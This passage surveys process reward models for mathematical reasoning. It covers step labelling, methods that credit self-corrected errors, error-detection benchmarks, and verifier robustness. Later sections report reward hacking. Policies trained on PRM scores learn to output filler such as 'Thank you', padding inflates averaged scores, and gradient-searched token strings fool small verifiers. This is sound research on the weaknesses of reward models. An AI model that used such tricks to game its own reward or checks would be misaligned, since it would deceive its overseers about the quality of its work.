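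Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy was around 30%, below where it had started. The next table gives the results when they used the minimum step score instead, averaged over five benchmarks. In the last column, the policy also got a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems.

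| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer key only | PRM and a tenth of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

Runs with the PRM reached the same accuracy as runs with the answer key alone in about 30% as many training steps. The final accuracies in the bottom row are averages over five benchmarks. The scores behind the 49.3 average 48.3, so either that average or one of the scores is a misprint. The jump to 53.3 comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where the combined method solved 33 of 40 problems and the answer key alone solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45% and 46%.

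Taking the minimum step score delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it. With the PRM as the only reward, the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, in one run at training step 270. A response with one harmless step has a high minimum, and the PRM scores that step without seeing what comes after it, so the score can't reflect the missing solution. Adding the answer key for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards in this mixed setup, training collapsed within five updates, after the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer.

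Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the PRM only to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. They give partial credit to the steps before that error and do not add up scores. In the worked example, step 1 would get some credit and steps 2 and 3 none. Their method beat both training on final answers alone and an earlier method that mixes the mean step score into the final reward.

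In the same study, 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first error, which came about a third of the way through on average. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This comparison favors continuation, because 32 continuations from each of the 32 failed attempts give up to 1,024 extra tries per problem.

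The cut-off matters here too. Flagging an error too late is worse than flagging it too early, because training then rewards the error itself, whereas an early flag takes some credit away from a correct step. This may be why Liu, Yu and colleagues sometimes got better results by rewarding only part of the prefix that the PRM had judged correct.

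## Checking long reasoning that corrects itself

Giving credit only up to the first error assumes that nothing after it is worth rewarding. That assumption is wrong in the second version of the worked example, where step 4 corrects the sign error and step 5 reaches the right answer. Models that reason at length before answering often produce this kind of reflective reasoning, in which they check, abandon or repair earlier steps.

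### Two questions about each step

A PRM for reasoning that corrects itself has to assess separately whether a step is wrong and whether an error is still unresolved after it.

| Step | Is the step itself wrong? | Is an error unresolved after it? | Label under the first-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | no | no | correct |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | yes | yes | wrong |
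| 3: substitute x = −1 | no | yes | wrong |
| 4: check, and correct x to 1 | no | no | wrong |
| 5: substitute x = 1 | no | no | wrong |

The first-error rule marks steps 4 and 5 wrong, although they correct the error in step 2. Taking the lowest step score similarly penalizes the solution for an error it later corrects. Hard Monte Carlo labels can make the opposite mistake and mark step 2 correct, because a completion sampled from that step may repair the error.

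Choosing between finished solutions mainly requires answering the second question, while auditing the reasoning or training a policy to make fewer mistakes requires answering both.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set had no errors, while every solution in the other contained an error that was later corrected. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each PRM accepted.

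| PRM | No errors | Error and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 79 | 27 |

The test counts every rejection as a mistake, which is fair only if the PRM is supposed to answer the second question. The repaired solutions may also be longer or come from harder problems, and either difference alone could lower the acceptance rate.

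### Labels that continue past the first error

Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. These rules label the steps of the worked example correct, wrong, wrong, correct, correct, which matches the answers to the second question. The rules don't cover every case. If step 4 had only noted that 51 is not 49, it would neither build on the error nor end it.

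OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, labeled 1.7 million steps using the rules. People then checked a sample, accepting a label only if the stated reason also made sense. By this standard, o1 was right 96.3% of the time and GPT-4o 66.8%, so the method depends on a strong judge.

With best-of-64 sampling on a 500-problem subset of MATH, the resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next best. Its step-level F1 was 82.8, against 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The F1 comparison is biased towards the new PRM because o1 also helped label the test set.

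A control experiment shows how much the labels after the first error contributed. All three PRMs in the table learned from o1's labels.

| Training labels | Best-of-64, MATH subset | Best-of-64, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 78.0 | 20.0 |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 79.2 | 16.7 |
| All steps | 79.2 | 23.3 |

The second PRM was trained on enough extra solutions to match the third in number of labels, and the two tied on MATH. The AIME scores correspond to six, five and seven problems out of 30. Labelling past the first error therefore gets more training data out of each solution, but the experiment gives little evidence that those labels are more useful than others. Best-of-N is also a weak test because it doesn't measure whether the PRM recognised a repair.

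The evidence against Monte Carlo labels is stronger. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours to label nearly a million steps, with eight completions per step. A PRM trained on those labels scored 2.6 points lower in best-of-64 than one trained on o1's labels for the same solutions. Hard labels based on completions from two different models agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions grew longer.

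### Discounting completions that repair the step

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps Monte Carlo labels but removes the false positives that come from repairs. A language model checks whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly revises or rejects the step being labelled. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for that step.

In the earlier example, step 2 got a positive hard label because two completions recovered from the sign error. Under the new rule neither counts, so the label becomes 0. This method labels whether the step was wrong, which was the first question, regardless of any later correction.

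With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both writing and judging the completions, agreement with human labels on PRM800K rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, which still left nearly a third of the labels wrong. Some correct steps get a 0 because the policy fails later, and the correction can't fix those labels.

To reduce the remaining errors, the researchers trained a PRM on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed from the PRM's score by more than a set amount with that score, and trained again. This risks reinforcing the PRM's own mistakes, but it raised average ProcessBench F1 from 44.3 (the paper's separate accuracies imply about 47) to 57.4. With the original, uncorrected labels, F1 was 30.4.

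### Scoring a thinking trace through its final answer

Many reasoning models write a long, disorderly thinking trace, then a tidy solution for the reader. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's scores for traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model largely overlapped, while its scores for their final solutions overlapped less. They attribute this to the verifier's training on tidy solutions, which rarely branch or backtrack.

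Their own PRM learns a score for each step of the trace that combines three measurements:

- alignment: how similar the step is to the corresponding step of the final solution, measured by comparing text embeddings
- quality: GPT-4o's judgment of whether the step is logically sound
- coherence: how much better the step fits the one before it than steps from unrelated traces do

The combined score weights each measurement by a softmax of the three values, so the highest value counts most, which can hide an error. "x = −1" is almost the same text as "x = 1", so the sign error might get 0.9 for alignment, 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for coherence. The weighted score would be 0.60, above the plain average of 0.50, even though the judge had rejected the step. Alignment also assumes that the trace and the solution have the same number of steps, but a trace with abandoned attempts will usually have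 more.

A second training target covers the whole trace. GPT-4o extracts the general strategy, a policy attempts the problem several times using that strategy, and the target is the share of attempts that succeed. The loss adds the squared error on this target to the average squared error on the steps.

Zou and colleagues tested ReasonFlux-PRM mostly by its usefulness. They had several PRMs each pick 1,000 of 59,000 traces for fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model. On the MATH subset, the model scored 84.8% with ReasonFlux-PRM-7B's selection, 78.8% with a set chosen by people, 77.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's selection and 68.4% with random traces. This is good evidence that ReasonFlux-PRM's scores can identify useful training data, but it doesn't show that they can locate an error or its correction.

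### Reasoning State Propagation

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* models errors and repairs directly. Its method, RSP, treats a solution as being in one of two states after each step. The state is sound if the current line of reasoning contains no unresolved error, and unsound otherwise. For each step t, the PRM predicts two probabilities:

- αₜ, the break probability: the chance that the step makes a sound state unsound
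- βₜ, the repair probability: the chance that the step makes an unsound state sound

Together they form a transition matrix.

| | Sound after step t | Unsound after step t |
|---|---|---|
| Sound before | 1 − αₜ | αₜ |
| Unsound before | βₜ | 1 − βₜ |

If gₜ is the probability that the state is sound after step t, then g₀ = 1 and

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ.

This is the step's score. The table applies the formula to the first four steps of the worked example, using invented probabilities. The repair probability has no effect at step 1 because there is nothing to repair yet.

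| Step | Break | Repair | Calculation | Score | Score without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | 0.05 | – | 1 × 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3: substitute x = −1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 4: check, and correct x to 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.11 × 0.98 + 0.89 × 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

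The low score at step 2 reflects the error, and the high score at step 4 reflects the repair. Without repair, the calculation reduces to CRM's product, which can only fall.

RSP places a break marker and a repair marker after the problem and after every step to get both probabilities from one forward pass. Two small networks then compare the hidden states at these markers before and after each step.

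### How RSP learns from final answers

RSP has two binary cross-entropy losses. The first compares each labelled step's score with its label, and the second compares the last step's score with whether the final answer was right.

If a solution with the scores above ends with the right answer and we take 0.91 as its final score, the outcome loss is −log 0.91, or about 0.1. Without repair, the loss would be about 2.5, and training could reduce it only by lowering the break probabilities, which would teach the verifier to accept the sign error.

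Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before the final answer is known, the probability that the state was sound after step 2 is 0.098. Learning that the answer was right raises it only to 0.104, because the reasoning could easily have made an error and then repaired it. If errors could not be repaired, a right answer would raise the probability to 1.

RSP is a Qwen3-4B model trained on a fifth of PRM800K, plus solutions labelled only by their final answers. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so RSP has to learn what a repair looks like from the other solutions. To test whether it had, the researchers used Qwen3-32B to judge about 10,000 pairs of adjacent steps. RSP generally gave higher repair probabilities to steps that fixed an error than to steps that left one in place.

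### Evidence for the repair probability

The next table shows the effect of removing parts of RSP. Beam search is guided search that keeps the best few prefixes, here four. Its column gives average accuracy on the MATH subset and Gaokao problems. The last column gives a policy's average accuracy after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 | Reinforcement learning |
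|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RSP | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| No repair | 73.6 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Final answers can't train earlier steps | 73.9 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Final answers only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |

Removing repair lowers the beam search score by 3.3 points and the ProcessBench score by 1.3. Having both kinds of label matters more. The ProcessBench drop may seem odd, since that benchmark measures only whether the first error is found and gives no credit for repairs. Repair may help there by keeping the PRM from learning to overlook early mistakes when the final answer is right.

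With the same search settings, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 64.8 in beam search, well below RSP. A plain classifier trained on RSP's data, with the outcome label applied to the last step, reached 69.3, so RSP's method accounts for about 3 points of its lead. On ProcessBench, the Qwen model leads 70.5 to 65.8. The paper reports that RSP wins on the MATH part by 71.5 to 67.3, but Zhang and colleagues reported 77.6 for the Qwen model on that part, which would reverse the result.

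One of the paper's own measurements suggests that RSP does less tracking than its design implies. The formula for the score can be rewritten as

gₜ = βₜ + κₜgₜ₋₁, where κₜ = 1 − αₜ − βₜ.

The factor κₜ measures how much the previous state matters. In the worked example, it is 0.88 at step 3, which changes little, and 0.08 at step 4, which determines the new state almost regardless of the previous one. In the trained model, the median κ is 0.092, and about half of all steps have a κ with an absolute value below 0.1. One would expect κ to be near 1 most of the time, because most steps in a solution neither break nor repair anything.

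The researchers describe this as selective propagation. But βₜ may usually act like an ordinary classifier's score for the whole prefix, with the earlier state adding little. That would also explain why removing repair hurts results on tests not designed around repairs. Without repair, the verifier can never recover from one mistaken low score early in a solution.

### Reasoning as a graph

LCA, the method that learns from final answers by weighting the most suspicious prefixes, assumes that errors are never repaired. To handle repaired errors, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes, in an appendix, representing the current reasoning as a graph in which each node is a premise or a conclusion, and arrows show which conclusions follow from which. A correction deletes the nodes it retracts.

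In the worked example, step 2 adds the node x = −1 and step 3 adds y = 29/3, with an arrow from the first to the second. Step 4 deletes both and adds x = 1. After each step, a program would turn the remaining graph back into a straightforward solution, and the PRM would estimate the probability that the solution contains an error. A step that lowers this probability has improved the reasoning, and a step that raises it has introduced an error or made one worse.

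The proposal could let a PRM trained on ordinary solutions score reflective ones without learning about repairs. It remains untested, and building the graph is the difficult part. If the program deleted x = −1 but kept y = 29/3, the PRM would correctly flag an error that the original solution no longer contained. Each deletion also changes the text, so the PRM could no longer score all the steps in one pass.

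### Finding errors in long traces and proofs

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a benchmark built from 1,236 traces by early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The traces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, and people labelled every section for errors. A checker has to find all the faulty sections, including those the model later corrected.

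The best checker, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of 40.8. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had 29.2, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (28.4) and o1-preview (27.0) used as judges. The prompted judges did worse on longer traces, while the PRMs stayed roughly level. The PRMs' F1 scores depend on the cut-off for flagging a section as an error, which was one standard deviation below the average section score. When no cut-off was used, the section that the Qwen PRM scored lowest was a real error in 49% of the traces. These checkers are all from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

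*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests checkers on 200 solutions, mostly proofs, that stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote for recent olympiad problems. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step fails if it is wrong, rests on an earlier mistake or lacks enough justification. Because the solutions are polished and don't include thinking traces, the benchmark tests how well checkers judge finished solutions more than how well they judge the corrections made along the way.

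Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 28.7 and GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker checkers failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. For example, one accepted a general claim that Gemini had proved for only a single input.

Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every step, instead of only locating the first error, raised its score from 52.5 to 62.8, though the same change hurt several weaker models. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Voting over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, perhaps because each check was too shallow to reveal the error.

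### How often reflection repairs an error

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model changes its answer after reaching one. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used a language model to find each point where a solution reached a candidate answer. In a check of 100 solutions, people agreed with 94% of what it extracted.

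Over 90% of the reflections between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reasoning after the first candidate answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Those figures understate how well models repair errors, because most first answers were already right and left reflection nothing to fix. If 70% of first answers are right and reflection adds 3 points, it has corrected a tenth of the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues also count only what follows a candidate answer as reflection. They would count step 4 of the worked example, because the solution had already reached x = −1, y = 29/3. If the model had caught the sign error right after step 2, they would have treated the correction as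 ordinary reasoning.

DeltaBench's human labels, which cover reflection anywhere in a trace, are not much more encouraging. About 68% of reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. DeltaBench uses traces selected as likely to contain errors, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

Training on reflection seems to help mainly by improving a model's first answer rather than its corrections. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Models trained on the longest versions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections.

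Modelling repair therefore has limited value for choosing between finished solutions, and the traces a PRM reads will contain far more rechecking that changes nothing than real correction. But even rare repairs can affect labels, because they can give a wrong step a positive hard Monte Carlo label.

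## How accuracy holds up on new problems and under optimisation

A PRM that works well on material like its training data may still fail on harder problems, in other subjects, or on text optimised to score highly. This optimisation need not be deliberate, because a policy trained with the PRM's score as its reward learns to write whatever raises that score, whether or not the reasoning improves.

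### Harder problems

ProcessBench problems range from grade-school level (GSM8K) to olympiad level (Omni-MATH). The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results, with the GSM8K figure first in each cell and the Omni-MATH figure second. The first three PRMs all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the last two rows are prompted judges.

| Verifier | F1 | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
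|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, Math-Shepherd labels | 62.5, 7.7 | 46.4, 4.0 | 95.9, 95.0 |
| PRM, PRM800K labels | 68.2, 44.3 | 53.1, 29.8 | 95.3, 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4, 66.3 | 72.0, 55.2 | 96.4, 83.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8, 21.0 | 61.8, 14.0 | 82.9, 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2, 53.5 | 70.0, 45.2 | 91.2, 65.6 |
| o1-mini | 93.2, 82.4 | 88.9, 74.8 | 97.9, 91.7 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepts nearly every solution, so it misses most errors. Skywork's PRM also misses most errors, and it rejects more than half of the correct solutions. This is probably because its scores estimate value and its cut-off was the one that worked best on GSM8K, where values are higher.

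Training on olympiad problems can't explain the gap between the first two rows, because PRM800K covers only MATH, and Math-Shepherd covers only MATH and GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to Monte Carlo labels, which may not suit other models' solutions and are wrong more often on hard problems. The controlled comparison described earlier supports this explanation, since training on a judge's labels gave twice the OlympiadBench score of training on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. PRM800K's carefully selected mistakes may also have contributed to the gap.

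Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's accuracy holds up even better, but its training data had both filtered labels and far more problems (about 500,000, against PRM800K's 12,000), so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Some of the decline comes from the benchmark. Flawed solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so there are more steps where the error could be. The first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. Still, o1-mini scores 82.4 on Omni-MATH, so lower-scoring models could improve substantially even with these labels.

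### Other subjects

Lee and colleagues compared four verifiers built on the same base model: a classifier and a critique-writing model, each in an ORM and a PRM version. On mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, the PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier. Both critique-writing models beat both classifiers, and the ORM version did slightly better than the PRM version.

The order changed on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects. When the verifiers chose among solutions from five policies, the generative ORM did best, the two classifiers performed about equally, and the generative PRM did worst. The ranking was the same with two other base models. The generative ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

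Lee and colleagues' first explanation is label noise. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled the MMLU-Pro steps, while the ORMs learned from an answer key. To test the effect of noise, the researchers randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels. The PRM classifier's accuracy fell sharply, but the generative PRM's did not. Noise could explain why the PRM classifier lost its lead, but not why the generative PRM came last.

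To explain this, Lee and colleagues point to how the training critiques were filtered. A critique for the generative PRM had to match the step labels up to the first error, which is difficult for a long solution, while one for the generative ORM only had to get the final verdict right. The filter left 94,156 critiques for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM, and it removed long solutions disproportionately. The generative PRM gained least over majority voting in the subjects where filtering had changed the mix of solution lengths most (a correlation of −0.63). But when Lee and colleagues refined the labels and relaxed the filter, more critiques survived, yet neither the mix of lengths nor the accuracy improved much. The explanation is plausible but still rests on a correlation.

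They also argue that PRMs miss recoveries, citing PRMs' poor results on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer. This test is unfair to PRMs because it scores them on whether the answer is right, so a PRM that detects the error and rejects the solution is marked wrong. Other researchers use the same 521 solutions but mark a PRM correct for finding the error. Many of these solutions may also contain no recovery, only a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

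Other features of the study also limit what the ranking shows about step-level checking. The PRMs had noisy labels, whereas the ORMs had exact ones. All the training used LoRA and supervised fine-tuning, but StepWiser's results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a large difference to a generative PRM. The verifiers couldn't run code. The study still gives a good reason to prefer an ORM for choosing answers when the only step labels are automatic and of doubtful quality. It provides little evidence on whether PRMs can locate errors in law or medicine, because no human-labelled steps were available to test that.

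Despite its advantage, the generative ORM was slow, taking 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either classifier. But the generative models lost little accuracy when trained on a single subject, while the classifiers lost a lot.

### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on programming, then used both to choose among candidate programs. The table shows their results averaged over four coding benchmarks.

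| Policy | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, worse in two and the same in two. With QwQ, the reasoning model, the advantage of either PRM over voting shrank to about a point.

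This result is encouraging for transfer, but it may reflect how the data was labelled more than its subject. The mathematics data drew on PRM800K's human labels, while a language model labelled the code data. Both PRMs also started from a general model that could already program, and the study has no baseline showing how well that model chooses programs without PRM training. A PRM that can choose a working program may also still be unable to find the faulty step in a broken one.

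### Edits that should not change the score

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses in verifiers by editing solutions without changing whether they were right. The edits padded solutions with restatements and redundant checks, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and added phrases such as "clearly". The researchers used 4,687 solutions, after asking a language model to plant errors in about half of the original set. The table shows how well each verifier's scores correlated with correctness, how much two of the edits weakened that correlation, and how often padding raised a score by more than a tenth.

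| Verifier | Correlation before | Drop, padding | Drop, reordering | Scores raised by padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – |

Confident phrases lowered the correlation by only 0.020 at most. The prompted judge's correlation changed the least, but it started lower. Even after padding, the Qwen PRM's correlation (0.345) was slightly above the judge's (0.330).

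The rule for combining step scores affects the padding result. Shihab and colleagues' analysis assumes the mean. If a solution has k steps with mean score r, and someone adds m steps with mean score s, the solution's score changes by

m(s − r) / (k + m).

The worked example's scores of 0.97, 0.10 and 0.06 have a mean of 0.38. Adding two restatements near the start, each scored 0.95, would raise the mean to 0.61. The minimum would stay at 0.06 unless the padding also changed how the PRM scored the original steps. The 47.6% figure therefore reflects a weakness of averaging as much as of the Qwen model. It also counts tiny increases in low scores, such as from 0.010 to 0.012.

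The reordering result also needs caution. People checked a sample of the reordered solutions and found that 11.3% were invalid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found, but they checked only 500 edited solutions by hand. Some invalid solutions may therefore remain, and a good PRM should give those lower scores.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made both harmless and damaging edits to solutions. They used the lowest step score as the solution's score for the Qwen PRM, and the last step's score for Skywork's. The table gives the average change in score.

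| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork 7B PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless rewording had little effect on either PRM's scores, as it should. A fluent step containing a false assumption barely changed the Skywork PRM's scores. It usually lowered the Qwen PRM's, though many of the corrupted solutions kept their high scores. The row for unrelated problems is unreliable because the paper's text describes the opposite pattern, with Skywork's scores falling by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changing.

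Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. Their data do not fully support this for the Qwen model, whose score falls by 0.85 when only the numbers in the problem change. A pure fluency detector's score would not fall that much. The tests also leave out implicit PRMs. These might be less robust to rewording, since Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on specific tokens.

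### Searching for text that fools the verifier

Random edits reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. Tiwari and colleagues also used the PRM's gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised each string on eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems and tested it on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

Adding 100 tokens raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on the new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The added text was mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's score fell slightly.

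This evidence doesn't show that the Qwen PRM is secure. The string came after the solution in Skywork's case, where the last score is read, but before the solution in Qwen's. The search also left Qwen's score on the training solutions lower than with no string (0.44 against 0.66), which suggests that the optimiser failed to find an effective string, not that none exists.

Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled solutions is a weak form of the same attack, because each extra sample is another chance for the verifier to overrate a wrong solution. This may be why the cross-entropy PRM in Li and Li's experiments became less accurate at selecting among one policy's solutions as N grew.

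### Policies trained on PRM scores

Reinforcement learning puts much stronger optimisation pressure on a PRM. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's small PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

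That sentence contains no error, so a verifier trained to find errors has no reason to reject it. The PURE policy exploited the same weakness with its "Thank you".

To see what the other policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, its average reward had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards. Rewording brought it down to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% didn't come from better reasoning either, or at least not from enough improvement to solve the problems. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the reward from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM by only about 0.02. A PRM can therefore look insensitive to style when tested with random edits and still reward particular phrasings that a policy will learn to use.

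This was close to a worst case, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems and so had few legitimate ways to earn reward. But stronger policies have also collapsed. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw a 7-billion-parameter policy produce repetitive text, as described in the discussion of CRM. When Ding and colleagues trained a policy of that size on PRM scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings.

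Ding and colleagues suggest that low-scoring early steps can cause training to penalise good steps that follow. Suppose four steps score 0.3, a fifth scores 1.0, and training compares each score with an average of 0.5. The early steps contribute 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8 and the good step contributes +0.5, for a total of −0.3. Training then makes the whole sequence less likely, including the good step, and the policy does better by stopping early. This explanation is unproven. To counter the effect, Ding and colleagues add a term for the final answer to every token's credit, which raises the credit throughout a right solution and lowers it throughout a wrong one.

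How a PRM is trained also seems to matter. Gadetsky and colleagues report that policies quickly exploited a PRM trained on human labels, while their unsupervised PRM failed less often and less severely. They do not claim to have eliminated exploitation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended up 4% more accurate with the unsupervised PRM as the reward than with an answer key.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) also trains the PRM against a generator, which learns to write errors the PRM misses while the PRM learns to detect them. This improved problem-solving accuracy by 3.4 points over the strongest PRM baseline, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of task. The gains show that the PRM generalises better, but not that it would stay accurate as the only reward in a long training run.

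### Do critiques make a verifier harder to exploit?

Rahman and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing verifiers with and without critiques. Across the six benchmarks in their main results, the policy averaged 34.5% before reinforcement learning. After training, it averaged 47.4% with critiques, 44.1% with step verdicts alone, and 43.9% with an answer key. In a separate control, random rewards produced no improvement, so the gains depended on what was rewarded.

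Critiques appear to help, but the comparison doesn't include a classifier with an output layer, and strict format rules protected both verifiers from the trick of appending an already solved problem. That trick got the verifier to check the wrong text, so more careful checking would not fix it.

Shihab and colleagues' prompted judge was steadier than the classifiers under simple edits, but nobody trained a policy against it. The evidence so far does not show that generative PRMs generally resist optimisation better than discriminative ones.

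### What best-of-N misses

Best-of-N can hide these weaknesses because many right answers, especially to hard problems, come from flawed solutions. Zheng and colleagues studied solutions from the 12 models used to build ProcessBench. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH had a faulty step. That is an even steeper rise than Zhang and colleagues found with one policy.

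On hard problems, scoring a process verifier by whether the solution it picks has the right final answer can penalise it for correctly rejecting faulty reasoning. Suppose two of eight solutions to an Omni-MATH problem reach the right answer, and each has a 43.4% chance of containing a faulty step, the rate in Zhang and colleagues' sample. If those chances are independent, there is a 19% chance that both solutions are flawed. A perfect process verifier would then have no sound solution to choose and might well pick one with a wrong answer, while a verifier that recognised right answers but ignored the reasoning would still pick one with the right answer.

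Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRMs could find the error in flawed solutions with right answers.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 | Errors located in these solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| LLM judge (same new data) | 65.3 | 26.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 38.2 |

A tenfold difference in how often verifiers find these errors corresponds to a difference of less than a point in best-of-8 accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model (ORM) that scores whole solutions, also reached nearly the same best-of-8 accuracy as the Qwen PRM of the same size, 68.9% against 69.3%. On ProcessBench, however, the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3.

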